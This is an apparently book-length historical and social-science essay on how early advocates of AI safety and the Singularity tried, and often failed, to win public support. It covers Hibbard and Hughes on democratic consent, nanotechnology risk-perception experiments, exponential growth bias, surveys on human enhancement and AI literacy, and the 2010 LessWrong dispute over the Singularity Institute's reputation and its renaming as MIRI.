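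Hibbard also made an argument that does not depend on voters being wise. Under the heading "The consent of the governed", Hibbard wrote that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should respect people enough to seek their agreement. This argument has limits, because a person who refuses a useful operation mostly harms themselves, whereas a majority that chose badly about AI could kill the minority as well. But a small team that chose badly could also kill people outside the team, without having sought their agreement.

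In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then guide the world towards it. The AI would take everyone into account without holding a vote. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, likened this to the Leninist idea that the Party perfectly expresses the will of the people. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer whom Hughes quoted, argued that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and that people could build an AI without selfish motives. Even if that is true, the public would have to trust the builders' claim that they had succeeded.

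Hibbard ended his part in the exchange on 30 May by writing that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI. Many people might reasonably trust neither. Despite the dispute, he won the Institute's prize for the best paper on AI safety in 2012 and became one of its research associates, according to his own list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. He also kept trying to reach the public. *The New York Times* printed several of his letters, including one on whether superintelligent machines would be partners or masters, but it did not publish the articles he submitted on AI transparency in 2019 and 2023.

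### Hughes and Carrico on democracy

Hughes had argued for involving the public a year before Hibbard did. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) wrote that libertarian transhumanists could not answer people's worries about whether new technology would be safe and who would get it. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, an Extropian board member, who said it did not matter what people do because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes wanted a democratic transhumanism that could win a mass following. He saw the beginnings of one in the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which suggested that a society worried about inequality could pay for genetic enhancements through social security.

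*Why democratic transhumanism*, a 2001 post to the Extropians' list, gives the reasoning behind this approach. According to the post, people oppose new technology chiefly because they fear that the rich and the corporations will use it against them, so transhumanists can reassure them by showing how governments could regulate it. Yudkowsky had blamed offended moral principles and *Star Trek*. Neither explanation came with a poll of the public, but they lead to very different kinds of outreach. Careful wording may calm people who are shocked by an idea, but it won't give people who fear losing power the share of control they need.

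Many transhumanists did not share Hughes's faith in democracy. Hughes reported that in the association's 2005 and 2007 member surveys, a third of respondents would not say that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing political system. He also quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that raising $100 million is "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change. Yudkowsky was probably right, but money can only replace politics if the people who raise it finish their work before anyone else does.

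Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the problem went deeper than individual members' opinions. In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing*, Carrico (2007) argued that talk of godlike machines favours rule by experts, even when the speaker sincerely supports democracy. He defined democracy as the idea that people "should have a say in the public decisions that affect them". Yudkowsky's claim that there was nothing worth voting on fits Carrico's description very well, but this does not show that the claim is false, because a hard takeoff could be bad for democracy and still happen. Carrico also criticised Hughes harshly, calling his movement "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult" in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009).

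Anissimov replied to Carrico that persuading the public to support advanced AI and nanotechnology was itself democratic, and that if societies chose to reject them, that would be "another legitimate decision". Yudkowsky had never conceded as much to Hibbard. Although Anissimov wanted a majority to support the technology, he hoped in the same comment that not too many people would take its most important form, self-improving AI, seriously, because more projects would mean more danger. Another commenter, who signed as "Utilitarian" under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), objected that Carrico valued democracy for its own sake rather than for its results. Evidence about voters' competence could not have settled that disagreement.

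Anissimov had also predicted that majorities would come to support funding for advanced AI and atom-by-atom manufacturing. Richard Jones, a British nanoscientist commenting on *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing*, wrote that he knew of no evidence for this. In the public meetings and attitude studies he was familiar with, people supported nanotechnology fairly strongly for practical purposes such as medicine, but generally did not react very positively to the grander claims.

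## Nanotechnology experiments on whether information wins support

A team led by Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, had tested something close to Anissimov's prediction in December 2006. Nanotechnology was the near-term example in Yudkowsky's 1996 outline. Ten years later, companies were using it in sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing, but about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so researchers could give people information and watch their opinions form.

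### The deficit model

Much of the outreach described so far relied on the hope that people who understood the technology would welcome it. Scholars who study public attitudes to science call this the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they lack information about it, and that experts can win them over by providing that information. Anyone who became an enthusiast by reading, as many Extropians did, could easily believe this. Polls also seemed to support the model, because the few people who knew something about nanotechnology viewed it most favorably.

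Critics of the model reply that listeners judge the source of information along with the facts. Their standard example comes from the sheep farms of Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Government scientists assumed the soil would lock the caesium away, so they told farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks. Clay does lock caesium away, but the hills are largely peat, and the last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted the scientists for making such mistakes and for ignoring what farmers knew about their own land. Given this distrust, more leaflets from the same scientists would not have helped much.

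Another criticism is that people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a benefit is worth a risk, or about who should receive the benefit. The polls also don't show whether learning about nanotechnology makes people like it, or whether people who already like new technology are more likely to learn about it.

### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. If information wins people over, those who read a balanced account of nanotechnology should become more favourable on average, especially if they knew nothing about it before. If people instead fit new facts to their existing values, some should become more favourable and others less, and the average might not change.

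The team recruited 1,862 American adults from an online panel and weighted the sample to resemble the country. Everyone read two sentences explaining that nanotechnology means measuring and making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 people read nothing more. The other 350 or so, chosen at random, also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks. The benefits included faster computers, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risks were that some of the materials might be harmful to breathe and that invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy.

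Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, and whether by a little or a lot. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with 4 the most favourable. They compared separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

The team measured values with 12 statements about hierarchy and equality and 18 about individual freedom and the community. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss claims that a technology is dangerous, because such claims are often reasons to restrain markets or challenge people in authority. Egalitarian communitarians tend to accept the same claims, because they already blame business for inequality and selfishness.

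| Group | No information | Balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| People who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information hardly changed the average opinion of nanotechnology, even among people new to the subject. But egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information and clearly less favourable with it. A likely reason is that "nanotechnology" meant nothing to most people until they read the two paragraphs, so they couldn't connect it with their values. The paragraphs described promising products, which would appeal to a supporter of free markets, as well as untested materials and hidden monitoring devices, which would worry a critic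 of big business.

These effects are small. The final gap of 0.24 is about a quarter of the distance between adjacent answers on the scale, and both groups stayed on the favourable side of the midpoint, 2.5. If the four combinations of values were about equally common, each included fewer than 90 informed people. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. The experiment is good evidence that a short balanced text does not persuade everyone, but weaker evidence of how much it polarises people.

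The team also had an explanation for the polls. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that people who are "enthused by technology" tend to learn about it before others do. Among people who had read no extra information, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns, nuclear power and gay marriage, a difference that reading about nanotechnology would not explain.

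Kahan and colleagues estimated that a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. The first description would fit quite a few Extropians. They had learned about nanotechnology and loved it, so they assumed that people in general would react the same way.

The experiment provides little evidence about other messages. Participants read two unattributed paragraphs once, and these covered food containers and skincare rather than machines that could replace the economy or consume the planet. The team published the study in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008; in print February 2009). It then ran further studies, which the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies describes, on whether who delivers a message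 and how they frame it can widen or narrow the split. Kahan and colleagues did not think that nanotechnology had to become as divisive as nuclear power, but they warned that the split could be larger outside the laboratory, where people choose what to read.

Given these results, Yudkowsky was probably right to want individualism and the word "Extropian" left out of the 1996 pamphlet, because egalitarian readers would have taken the libertarian label as a sign that they were supposed to be on the other side.

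### Ten doublings

Kurzweil blamed disbelief on a different weakness, people's habit of extending recent experience in a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have found it many times. In the best-known study, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose faster and faster and asked them to predict its value several years ahead. Ninety percent gave less than half the figure the researchers considered correct.

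Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised such answers with a simple model, which *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* restates. If a quantity grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step, people continue the series as though the factor were *αe*^(*βb*), where *α* is about 1 and *β* is usually below 0.2. For example, if a quantity doubles at each step, people with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 continue the series as though it grew by a factor of 2^0.2, an increase of about 15% per step. After ten steps they expect it to be four times as large, when it is actually 1,024 times as large.

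Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and presented it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. Later experiments do not depend on it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends on scatterplots. Participants continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy, whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number.

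An experiment on epidemics gives a clearer idea of the size of the error. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, the correct answers correspond to 974 cases of a disease growing for 30 days. If the number doubles every three days, there are ten doublings:

- after 3 days, 974 × 2 = 1,948 cases
- after 15 days, 974 × 2⁵ = 31,168 cases
- after 30 days, 974 × 2¹⁰ = 997,376 cases

Adding another 974 cases every three days would give 10,714. The median guess was 256,000, close to what eight doublings would give. Another group got almost the same problem, stated as 26% growth per day. Its median guess was 15,000, less than a sixtieth of the right answer and not far above the 8,571 that linear growth would give.

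Kurzweil's century of progress also contains ten doublings, one per decade. These results suggest that a writer should do much better by saying that progress doubles every ten years than by saying that it grows by 7% a year, though both describe the same curve. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people also estimated much more accurately from logarithmic graphs, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Kurzweil plotted many of his trends that way.

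Warning people about exponential growth bias is less useful. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants asked to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, and then most guessed too low themselves. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that mathematical training does not reliably remove the bias either.

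Correcting people's misperceptions of exponential growth can change what they support. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes how they took some participants through the arithmetic in smaller steps. These participants made better estimates and were more willing to support social distancing than those who did not get this help.

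The information worked here because almost everyone already wanted fewer people to catch the virus. Once they saw how many cases were coming, they had more reason, by their own standards, to stay at home. People have no such shared view of the Singularity. Someone who learns that change will be far faster than they thought may be delighted or horrified, and a better grasp of doubling will make either feeling stronger.

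The bias may also sometimes be a sensible use of experience, because many things that grow exponentially for a while, including epidemics, eventually slow down. In the epidemic experiments, the researchers fixed the growth rate, so they could mark answers right or wrong. Nobody can do that for technology, whose growth rate Hanson and Leitl disputed in 1996 even though both understood the arithmetic.

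### The reversal test

People who accept the forecast may still prefer things as they are. In a classroom experiment, researchers gave some students mugs and others chocolate bars, then let everyone swap. About 90% kept what they had. If which gift they received first had made no difference, roughly half should have swapped.

This preference for the present state of things is called status quo bias. In *The reversal test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that it affects judgements about human enhancement, and proposed a way to detect it. They imagined a safe and affordable technology that raises human intelligence. Someone who thinks using it would be bad overall should ask whether lowering intelligence would be bad too. If they think so, they are claiming that people happen to be about as intelligent as they should be. Very few of the many possible levels of intelligence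 can be the best, so Bostrom and Ord thought it fair to ask for a reason to believe that the present one is. Judging only by consequences, they concluded that the case for cognitive enhancement was "very strong".

An obvious reply is that the change itself may be disruptive or risky, even if the new level would be better. Bostrom and Ord answered with a second thought experiment. A poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would use it. Later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless they reverse the therapy. Few people would want to reverse it. In this case people become more intelligent by doing nothing, and anyone who welcomes that needs to explain why they would reject higher intelligence in the ordinary case.

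*Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's concession that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is "always unjustified". A later critic argued that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The test is certainly harder to use on the Singularity than on intelligence. A person can pass it by wanting a change in the other direction, and many people who dislike rapid technological change would welcome a slowdown. The test also works best on a quantity that can go up or down a little, while the Singularity is supposed to be a break with everything before it. Even if a slightly higher IQ would be good, a mind far beyond human understanding might not be.

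### What people say about longer lives and better brains

Lifespan is one of Bostrom and Ord's best cases, since few people want to die sooner. In the Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), a telephone survey of 2,012 American adults, 56% said they would refuse treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more, and 38% said they would accept. But respondents did not simply prefer current lifespans. Their median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years longer than the average at the time, and 63% thought that medical advances that prolong life were generally good.

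These opinions do not seem very firm. Only 9% named an ideal lifespan above 100 years, yet 38% would take a treatment to reach 120. Even if the 38% includes everyone who named no age, about a fifth of the sample must have chosen an ideal of 100 or less and then wanted the treatment. Over half had never heard of the idea before the interview.

Pew also surveyed 4,726 American adults about three technologies that would improve healthy people (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac, 2016, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*). About half (48%) would want gene editing to protect their baby from serious disease, but only 35% would want synthetic blood that made them stronger and faster, and 32% a brain chip that improved concentration. These results count against Watson's advice to open the 1996 pamphlet with a helpful brain chip, which had seemed the gentle choice. But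 she was right to reassure readers that they could keep control. A third of respondents said they would find the chip more acceptable if its user could turn it off, and half said they would find it less acceptable if its effects were permanent.

Larger improvements were less popular. Among respondents, 47% considered synthetic blood an appropriate use of technology if it let people match their own peak performance, but only 28% did if it took them far beyond any known human. Yudkowsky's shock levels would predict this pattern. This also means that a speaker who corrects listeners' exponential growth bias may lose some of their support, because they will then expect a larger change.

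Ignorance may still explain some of the resistance. In both surveys, people who had heard of a technology were more favourable to it. But Funk and colleagues warned, as Kahan did, that people who already like new technology may be the ones who read about it.

The reasons people gave had more to do with values and trust. Of those who called gene editing for babies morally unacceptable, 34% mentioned God's plan and 26% said it disrupted nature or crossed a line. Among highly religious Americans, 64% thought it was meddling with nature, compared with 28% of the least religious, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, sex and race. In the 2013 survey, however, belief in God and attendance at services had little or no connection with views on living to 120, so religious people seem to be troubled more by changing the body than by prolonging its life.

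Worries about fairness and safety were more widespread than religious objections. Nearly three-quarters of the 2016 respondents expected brain chips to increase inequality, because only the wealthy would get them at first, and about as many expected people to use them before anyone fully understood the effects. In 2013, 79% thought everyone should be able to get life-extending treatment, but 66% thought only the rich would. Explaining how the treatment works would not address these worries, because people would want to know who would pay for it and who would test it. This supports Hughes's view that transhumanists needed policies as well as explanations.

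The 2013 survey also suggests that the Extropians were looking for sympathisers among the wrong people. Their mailing list included few Black or Hispanic Americans, who were more likely than white Americans to think that much longer lives would be good for society. It also included few people with less education and lower incomes, who were slightly more favourable than those with more.

### People who know less about AI

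With AI, by contrast, people who know less are sometimes more enthusiastic. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, first surveyed people's expectations. Of 301 people in an online sample, 64% expected those who knew more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

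Tully and colleagues then found the reverse in most of their studies. They gave 234 American undergraduates a 25-question test on AI and showed them a report ChatGPT had written. The students rated how far they would let such a program do their assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Ratings fell by an average of 0.05 for each extra correct answer on the test, or half a point for ten. In another study, 401 people reported how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, and again those who knew less had used them more. This is surprising because using AI ought to teach people something about it.

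The researchers also compared 27 countries, matching a measure of each country's AI expertise with a poll on whether people agreed that AI products made life easier, had more benefits than drawbacks, and so on. They estimated that agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the expertise score of another. This comparison is the weakest part of the work, because the measure mostly counts specialists and barely reflects what an average citizen knows. Controlling for the countries' levels of development also reduced the effect by about 40%.

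Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical. Such people feel awe when a program writes a poem or predicts whether a joke is funny, because the task seems to need feelings or a sense of humour. People who know how the program works feel less awe. Two results support this explanation. In a sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less were more likely to call AI magical, and this partly accounted for their greater preference for AI over humans. In another study, when tasks did not seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were instead the ones keener to use AI.

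Knowledge explains only a small part of the differences between people. Judging from the test statistics, it accounted for about 5% of the variation among the students, 10% in the sample of 1,006, and under 1% in a study of readiness to adopt AI products. More importantly, using AI is different from approving of it, and someone can gladly use a chatbot while wanting the government to stop the next one. Among the 1,000 participants in that last study, people who knew less were more interested in AI products, but they also thought AI less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity.

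This leaves anyone promoting the Singularity with an awkward choice between explaining AI and preserving people's awe of it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks marketers where to draw the line between creating excitement about AI and misleading people. Awe that depends on not knowing how the program works fails Yudkowsky's test of invariance under the whole story. Teaching people how AI works might make them less afraid of it and also less eager to use it, but Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and did not try teaching them.

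## The 2010 dispute over reputation and public relations

People who came across the argument about superintelligence usually knew who was making it and often already had an opinion of that person, whereas participants in the nanotechnology experiments read unsigned paragraphs. In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that the Singularity Institute's own staff were turning people against its cause. The post is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future, but most of those who replied had AI in mind.

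### How one claim could damage a whole cause

The obvious way to make people think about existential risk is to talk about it. The student thought that this could backfire, as follows:

1. A listener hears an advocate say something unbelievable.
2. The listener thinks less of the advocate's other claims.
3. If the listener knows which cause the advocate supports, the cause loses standing too.
4. Other people, who may never have heard the remark, avoid the subject so that nobody will link them with it.
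5. Fewer people work on the risk than if the advocate had kept quiet, so the risk increases.

For the third step, the student borrowed an analogy from another LessWrong writer, Yvain, who compared the mind to a website where readers vote things up and down. Someone allergic to cats marks them down a few points, and someone who enjoys a witty remark by Richard Dawkins marks atheism up. The advocate's claim can do damage even if it is true, because listeners will also reject a true claim that they cannot check.

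The student cited Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague would watch for another Yudkowsky to take over the project, since Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could. People could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, and the student thought people react especially badly to anything that looks like a bid for status. Most of the clever people the student had met who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

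That is one person's impression of some acquaintances, but a commenter also quoted academics who already cared about existential risk. One felt such "extreme distaste" for Yudkowsky that it was hard to cooperate with any organisation that included him, which is very close to the third step. Another called him a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. Yudkowsky replied that he had written his first program at five or six. Some of the damage evidently came from rumours, which more careful wording would not have prevented.

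The student concluded that donations to the Institute were probably making extinction more likely, and advised donors to withhold money until the staff were more careful about what they said. Yudkowsky's 2000 formula for the value of outreach had counted a reader who walks away as no loss. But if a talk wins one helper and puts off 100 other people, each of whom had a 1% chance of becoming a helper through somebody else, it gains one helper and loses one on average. The result depends on whether anyone else would have reached those people, and in 2010 few others were trying.

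### The replies

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Institute, accepted that it had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was positive. The student reported this fairly and said that reasonable people could disagree, though neither of them had any figures.

As the student understood him, Vassar thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth reaching. Yudkowsky put it more mildly, writing that he was concerned with "the top 5% rather than the average case". But the student was complaining that the remarks drove away people in that top 5%. Nobody can read everything, so an intelligent person who has heard mostly bad things about a writer may sensibly read someone else. Another commenter pointed out that many wealthy people are not especially rational, and that their money would still help.

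Others blamed the idea itself for the bad reputation. The student had raised the same complaint in a comment before the post appeared, and one person replied that people would have called the project crazy 15 years earlier too, whatever the Institute did. If so, better manners would not help much. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was an obvious comparison, because it was publishing academic work on the same risks. One commenter recommended it to donors who wanted an academically respectable account, but nobody seems to have checked whether outsiders thought better of it than of the Institute.

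Some readers thought that caution would reduce credibility. One used to watch Yudkowsky's filmed debates anxiously, expecting him to back away from his stranger views, and came to admire him for defending them. Another asked what Yudkowsky should say if asked directly whether his work mattered more than nearly everyone else's. The student answered that public relations people routinely reveal some things only when asked. Yudkowsky's rules from 2000 allowed this, but the meteorite remark broke his rule that the highlights should be harmless on their own.

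The commenters also disagreed about an incident from the previous month. A LessWrong writer called Roko had suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew about it and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and Roko left the site. One sympathetic newcomer called this an "extreme PR disaster", while another commenter doubted that anyone except regular readers at that month's Singularity Summit had heard of it. The newcomer was right in the long run, as "Roko's basilisk" became one of the best-known things about LessWrong. In 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

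The student's criticism had a similar problem. Someone noticed that it had quickly become the first Google result for "singularity existential risk", so newcomers searching for the subject would first read an argument about why its advocates seemed mad.

Six weeks later the student published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes, including criticising without praising, stating very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons, and posting during the Summit, when the Institute's staff were too busy to reply. Some readers had decided that the student was hostile and stopped listening, which is slight evidence that the messenger matters. But long conversations with Shulman had cleared up "crucial misconceptions" on the student's side, which suggests that people can repair their reputations. In 2014 the student added a note to the original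 post, calling its picture of the Institute "somewhat unrepresentative" and its concerns legitimate but less important than they had seemed. The student no longer thought that the criticisms applied.

### Goertzel and psychic powers

LessWrong readers sometimes judged their own critics in the way the student had described. One commenter asked how persuasive Yudkowsky's work could be if it had failed to convince Goertzel, who knew it well. Another answered that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his opinion counted for little, and later compared him to a creationist. A long argument followed, partly about a sympathetic book on psychic research by Broderick, who wrote *The Spike*. One participant wrote that somebody's defence of Goertzel on this point was extremely weak evidence against Goertzel's views on AI.

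This is partly reasonable, because a person who judges evidence badly on one subject is more likely to judge it badly on another, so their opinion deserves less weight. But discounting an opinion can only return listeners to what they thought before they heard it. It gives them no reason to believe the opposite.

An exception is when the listener believes the speaker is the cause's best advocate. If even that person seems foolish, the listener may reasonably suspect that no good argument exists. In 2010 Yudkowsky was probably the best-known person warning about superintelligence, so his remarks could damage the idea far more than an obscure supporter's could.

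In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) summarised the Institute's argument in three steps: somebody builds an advanced AI without a proof that it is safe, it probably has a hard takeoff, and the result is probably a superhuman machine whose values leave no room for people. He thought the argument made sense "if you accept the premises", but he did not accept them. His disagreement had little to do with anyone's reputation, so better public relations would not have changed his mind.

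### Nothing for them to do

In May 2009, *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* (Roko, 2009) asked how to change the opinions of millions of people. Roko was responding to a website that Anissimov had named after the new *Terminator* film, in which an AI called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. He had talked to many clever people about the danger, and almost all of them found a reason to do nothing, even if it was only "oh, ok, that's interesting. Anyway, about my new car…". He suspected that most people copy their opinions from those around them. In his example, people recycled food containers and unplugged their phone chargers because this had become accepted, not because they had studied carbon emissions.

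A reader called mattnewport turned the example against him, asking why concern about AI would do any better if widespread concern about the environment had mostly produced gestures. Apart from donating to the Institute, he could not think of anything useful for an average person to do, and he thought they might well do something counterproductive. Environmental gestures can achieve very little. The physicist David MacKay, whose work Roko had recommended, calculated that leaving a phone charger unplugged all day saves only as much energy as a driver uses in one second.

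Another reader, jimmy, had already tried the experiment on two friends. The first agreed that AI was a big problem but did not seem likely to do anything differently, such as giving less of his time to cancer fundraisers. The second was terrified, asked how anyone could go on living normally, and decided to stick his "head in the sand" because he was so unlikely to make a difference. Sandberg had predicted this kind of passivity in 1996.

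Roko replied that public opinion leads to serious research and planning, which lead to solutions. He pointed to new British nuclear power stations and a large hydroelectric scheme on the Severn estuary. The government dropped the Severn scheme the following year, but Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 under climate policies that depended on public support. People achieve almost nothing by unplugging a charger, but they can help to close a power station by voting. Mattnewport had considered people as donors and helpers but not as voters, which was the only role Hibbard wanted them to play.

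His objection was still a good one in 2009, because voters need something to vote for and no government had a plan for superintelligence. The Institute also preferred to keep governments out. A newcomer to the 2010 discussion said that, to outsiders, an organisation "sets off further alarm bells" when it tells people a problem is too complicated for them but that they can give it money. The newcomer also pointed out that a bad reputation need not hurt fundraising, since a person who thinks the Institute is mad gives no less than one who has never heard of it. The Institute could therefore raise more money by dividing opinion sharply than by making everyone mildly sympathetic. Dividing opinion would not work on researchers, who need the respect of their colleagues.

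### Researchers or the public

Richard Kennaway, who also replied to Roko in 2009, thought that AI researchers were the only audience that mattered. He put their number at a few thousand at most and assumed they had all heard of the issue. Roko answered that almost nobody in his own AI research department had heard of it. He also argued that the public had to understand the issue, because researchers need funding, politicians control much of it, and "Joe public" elects the politicians. Another reader looked through a recent journal on pattern recognition, found papers on handwriting and faces, and concluded that there was "nothing foomy here" ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). Three years later, neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition.

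Leading researchers wanted to calm the public. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scientific society for AI, suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Hibbard (2010) quoted this with disapproval in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*. He also quoted Kurzweil's assurance that AI would share human values "because it will be us".

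In January 2011 the American public radio network NPR broadcast a story about the Singularity and the Institute. arundelo (2011) shared it on LessWrong in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, and readers were pleased that a national programme had taken the subject fairly seriously. But one of them cringed because the only quotation from Yudkowsky included the phrase "intergalactic civilization", which was three levels above the average person on Yudkowsky's scale of future shock.

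A reader called XiXiDu replied that the phrase might suit one audience but not the other. He wrote that if the Institute wanted academics to take it seriously, it should never have put "Singularity" in its name. But he added that almost nobody outside universities would care about an academic treatment of safe AI, while many people would read on if they heard that a superhuman AI might destroy an intergalactic civilisation. The next commenter asked which audience was more important.

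A message alarming enough to interest the public would also make enemies of AI researchers, who depended on grants. One researcher had complained that the Institute was making their code "look like a nuclear warhead". A reader suggested presenting the Institute as a policy group that worried about dangerous technologies in general, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another wanted to start with mass unemployment and let people work their way up to the rest. He said he had tried this on NPR's website without success.

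### The new name

The Institute decided in favour of researchers. In 2012 it asked LessWrong readers for new names in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, because the word "Singularity" might be keeping away "many of the people we care most about reaching". Readers gave plenty of evidence for this, all of it anecdotal. One knew a distinguished academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name. Others found that people assumed it belonged to Kurzweil, or confused it with Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for a two-month course.

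The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the larger change behind this. After 12 years of mostly building a movement, the staff declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because the Institute now had enough supporters to supply researchers it could hire. Singularity University had bought the Singularity Summit, and a separate organisation had taken over rationality training.

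At the end of January the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons. As part of the sale, it had agreed to change its name to end the confusion with Singularity University. Researchers had also told it in market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that a general name would still fit if the work changed. The new name was easy to spell and reflected the turn towards technical research. The mission stayed the same. The announcement did not mention that some people thought "Singularity" sounded mad, though the word "partisan" politely expressed a similar concern.

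The staff still talked to outsiders. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports a few general talks and a new website, and describes a less direct approach. The staff would introduce people to ideas such as global catastrophic risks and applied rationality, rather than explain superintelligence, to reduce the inferential distance to the main argument. This resembled the first-step documents of 2000, except that newcomers might never learn that there was a second step. Relations with AI researchers improved in these years, but it is hard to tell how much the name contributed, because *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the improvement to Luke Muehlhauser's time as executive director, when he made the organisation more professional. A decade later, MIRI again put communications ahead of research.

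### Whether a strange messenger is worse than silence

Psychologists had studied part of the student's argument decades earlier. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles and varied only the supposed source. They attributed one article, on whether anyone could build an atomic submarine, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later studies have generally confirmed that trusted sources persuade more people at first.

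This supports the second step of the student's argument but not the conclusion. The distrusted sources persuaded fewer people than the trusted ones, but on average they were still slightly more persuasive than saying nothing. The experiment doesn't perfectly match the 2010 case, because a reader of one article can forget who wrote it, while people who kept hearing about superintelligence also kept hearing about Yudkowsky.

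More recent experiments have examined the third step, in which one advocate damages a whole cause. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme protests, such as blocking traffic, reduced support for the protesters' movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group made people more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. An extravagant claim about saving the planet is closer to a radical aim, so these experiments give little reason to think that Yudkowsky helped people like Bostrom by making them look moderate. They do show that people can distinguish between advocates of the same cause.

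Later events count against the student's more alarming conclusion. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with two of the three scientists who had shared a Turing Award for deep learning, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Yudkowsky had not become any more tactful in the meantime, so any harm he had done to the idea's reputation did not last.

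It might have recovered sooner without him. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking gave people more respectable sources to cite, as the student would have recommended. But AI also improved enormously, which made the idea sound less strange no matter who said it. That fits the view that the idea itself had been the problem. Both changes happened over the same few years, so nobody can separate their effects.

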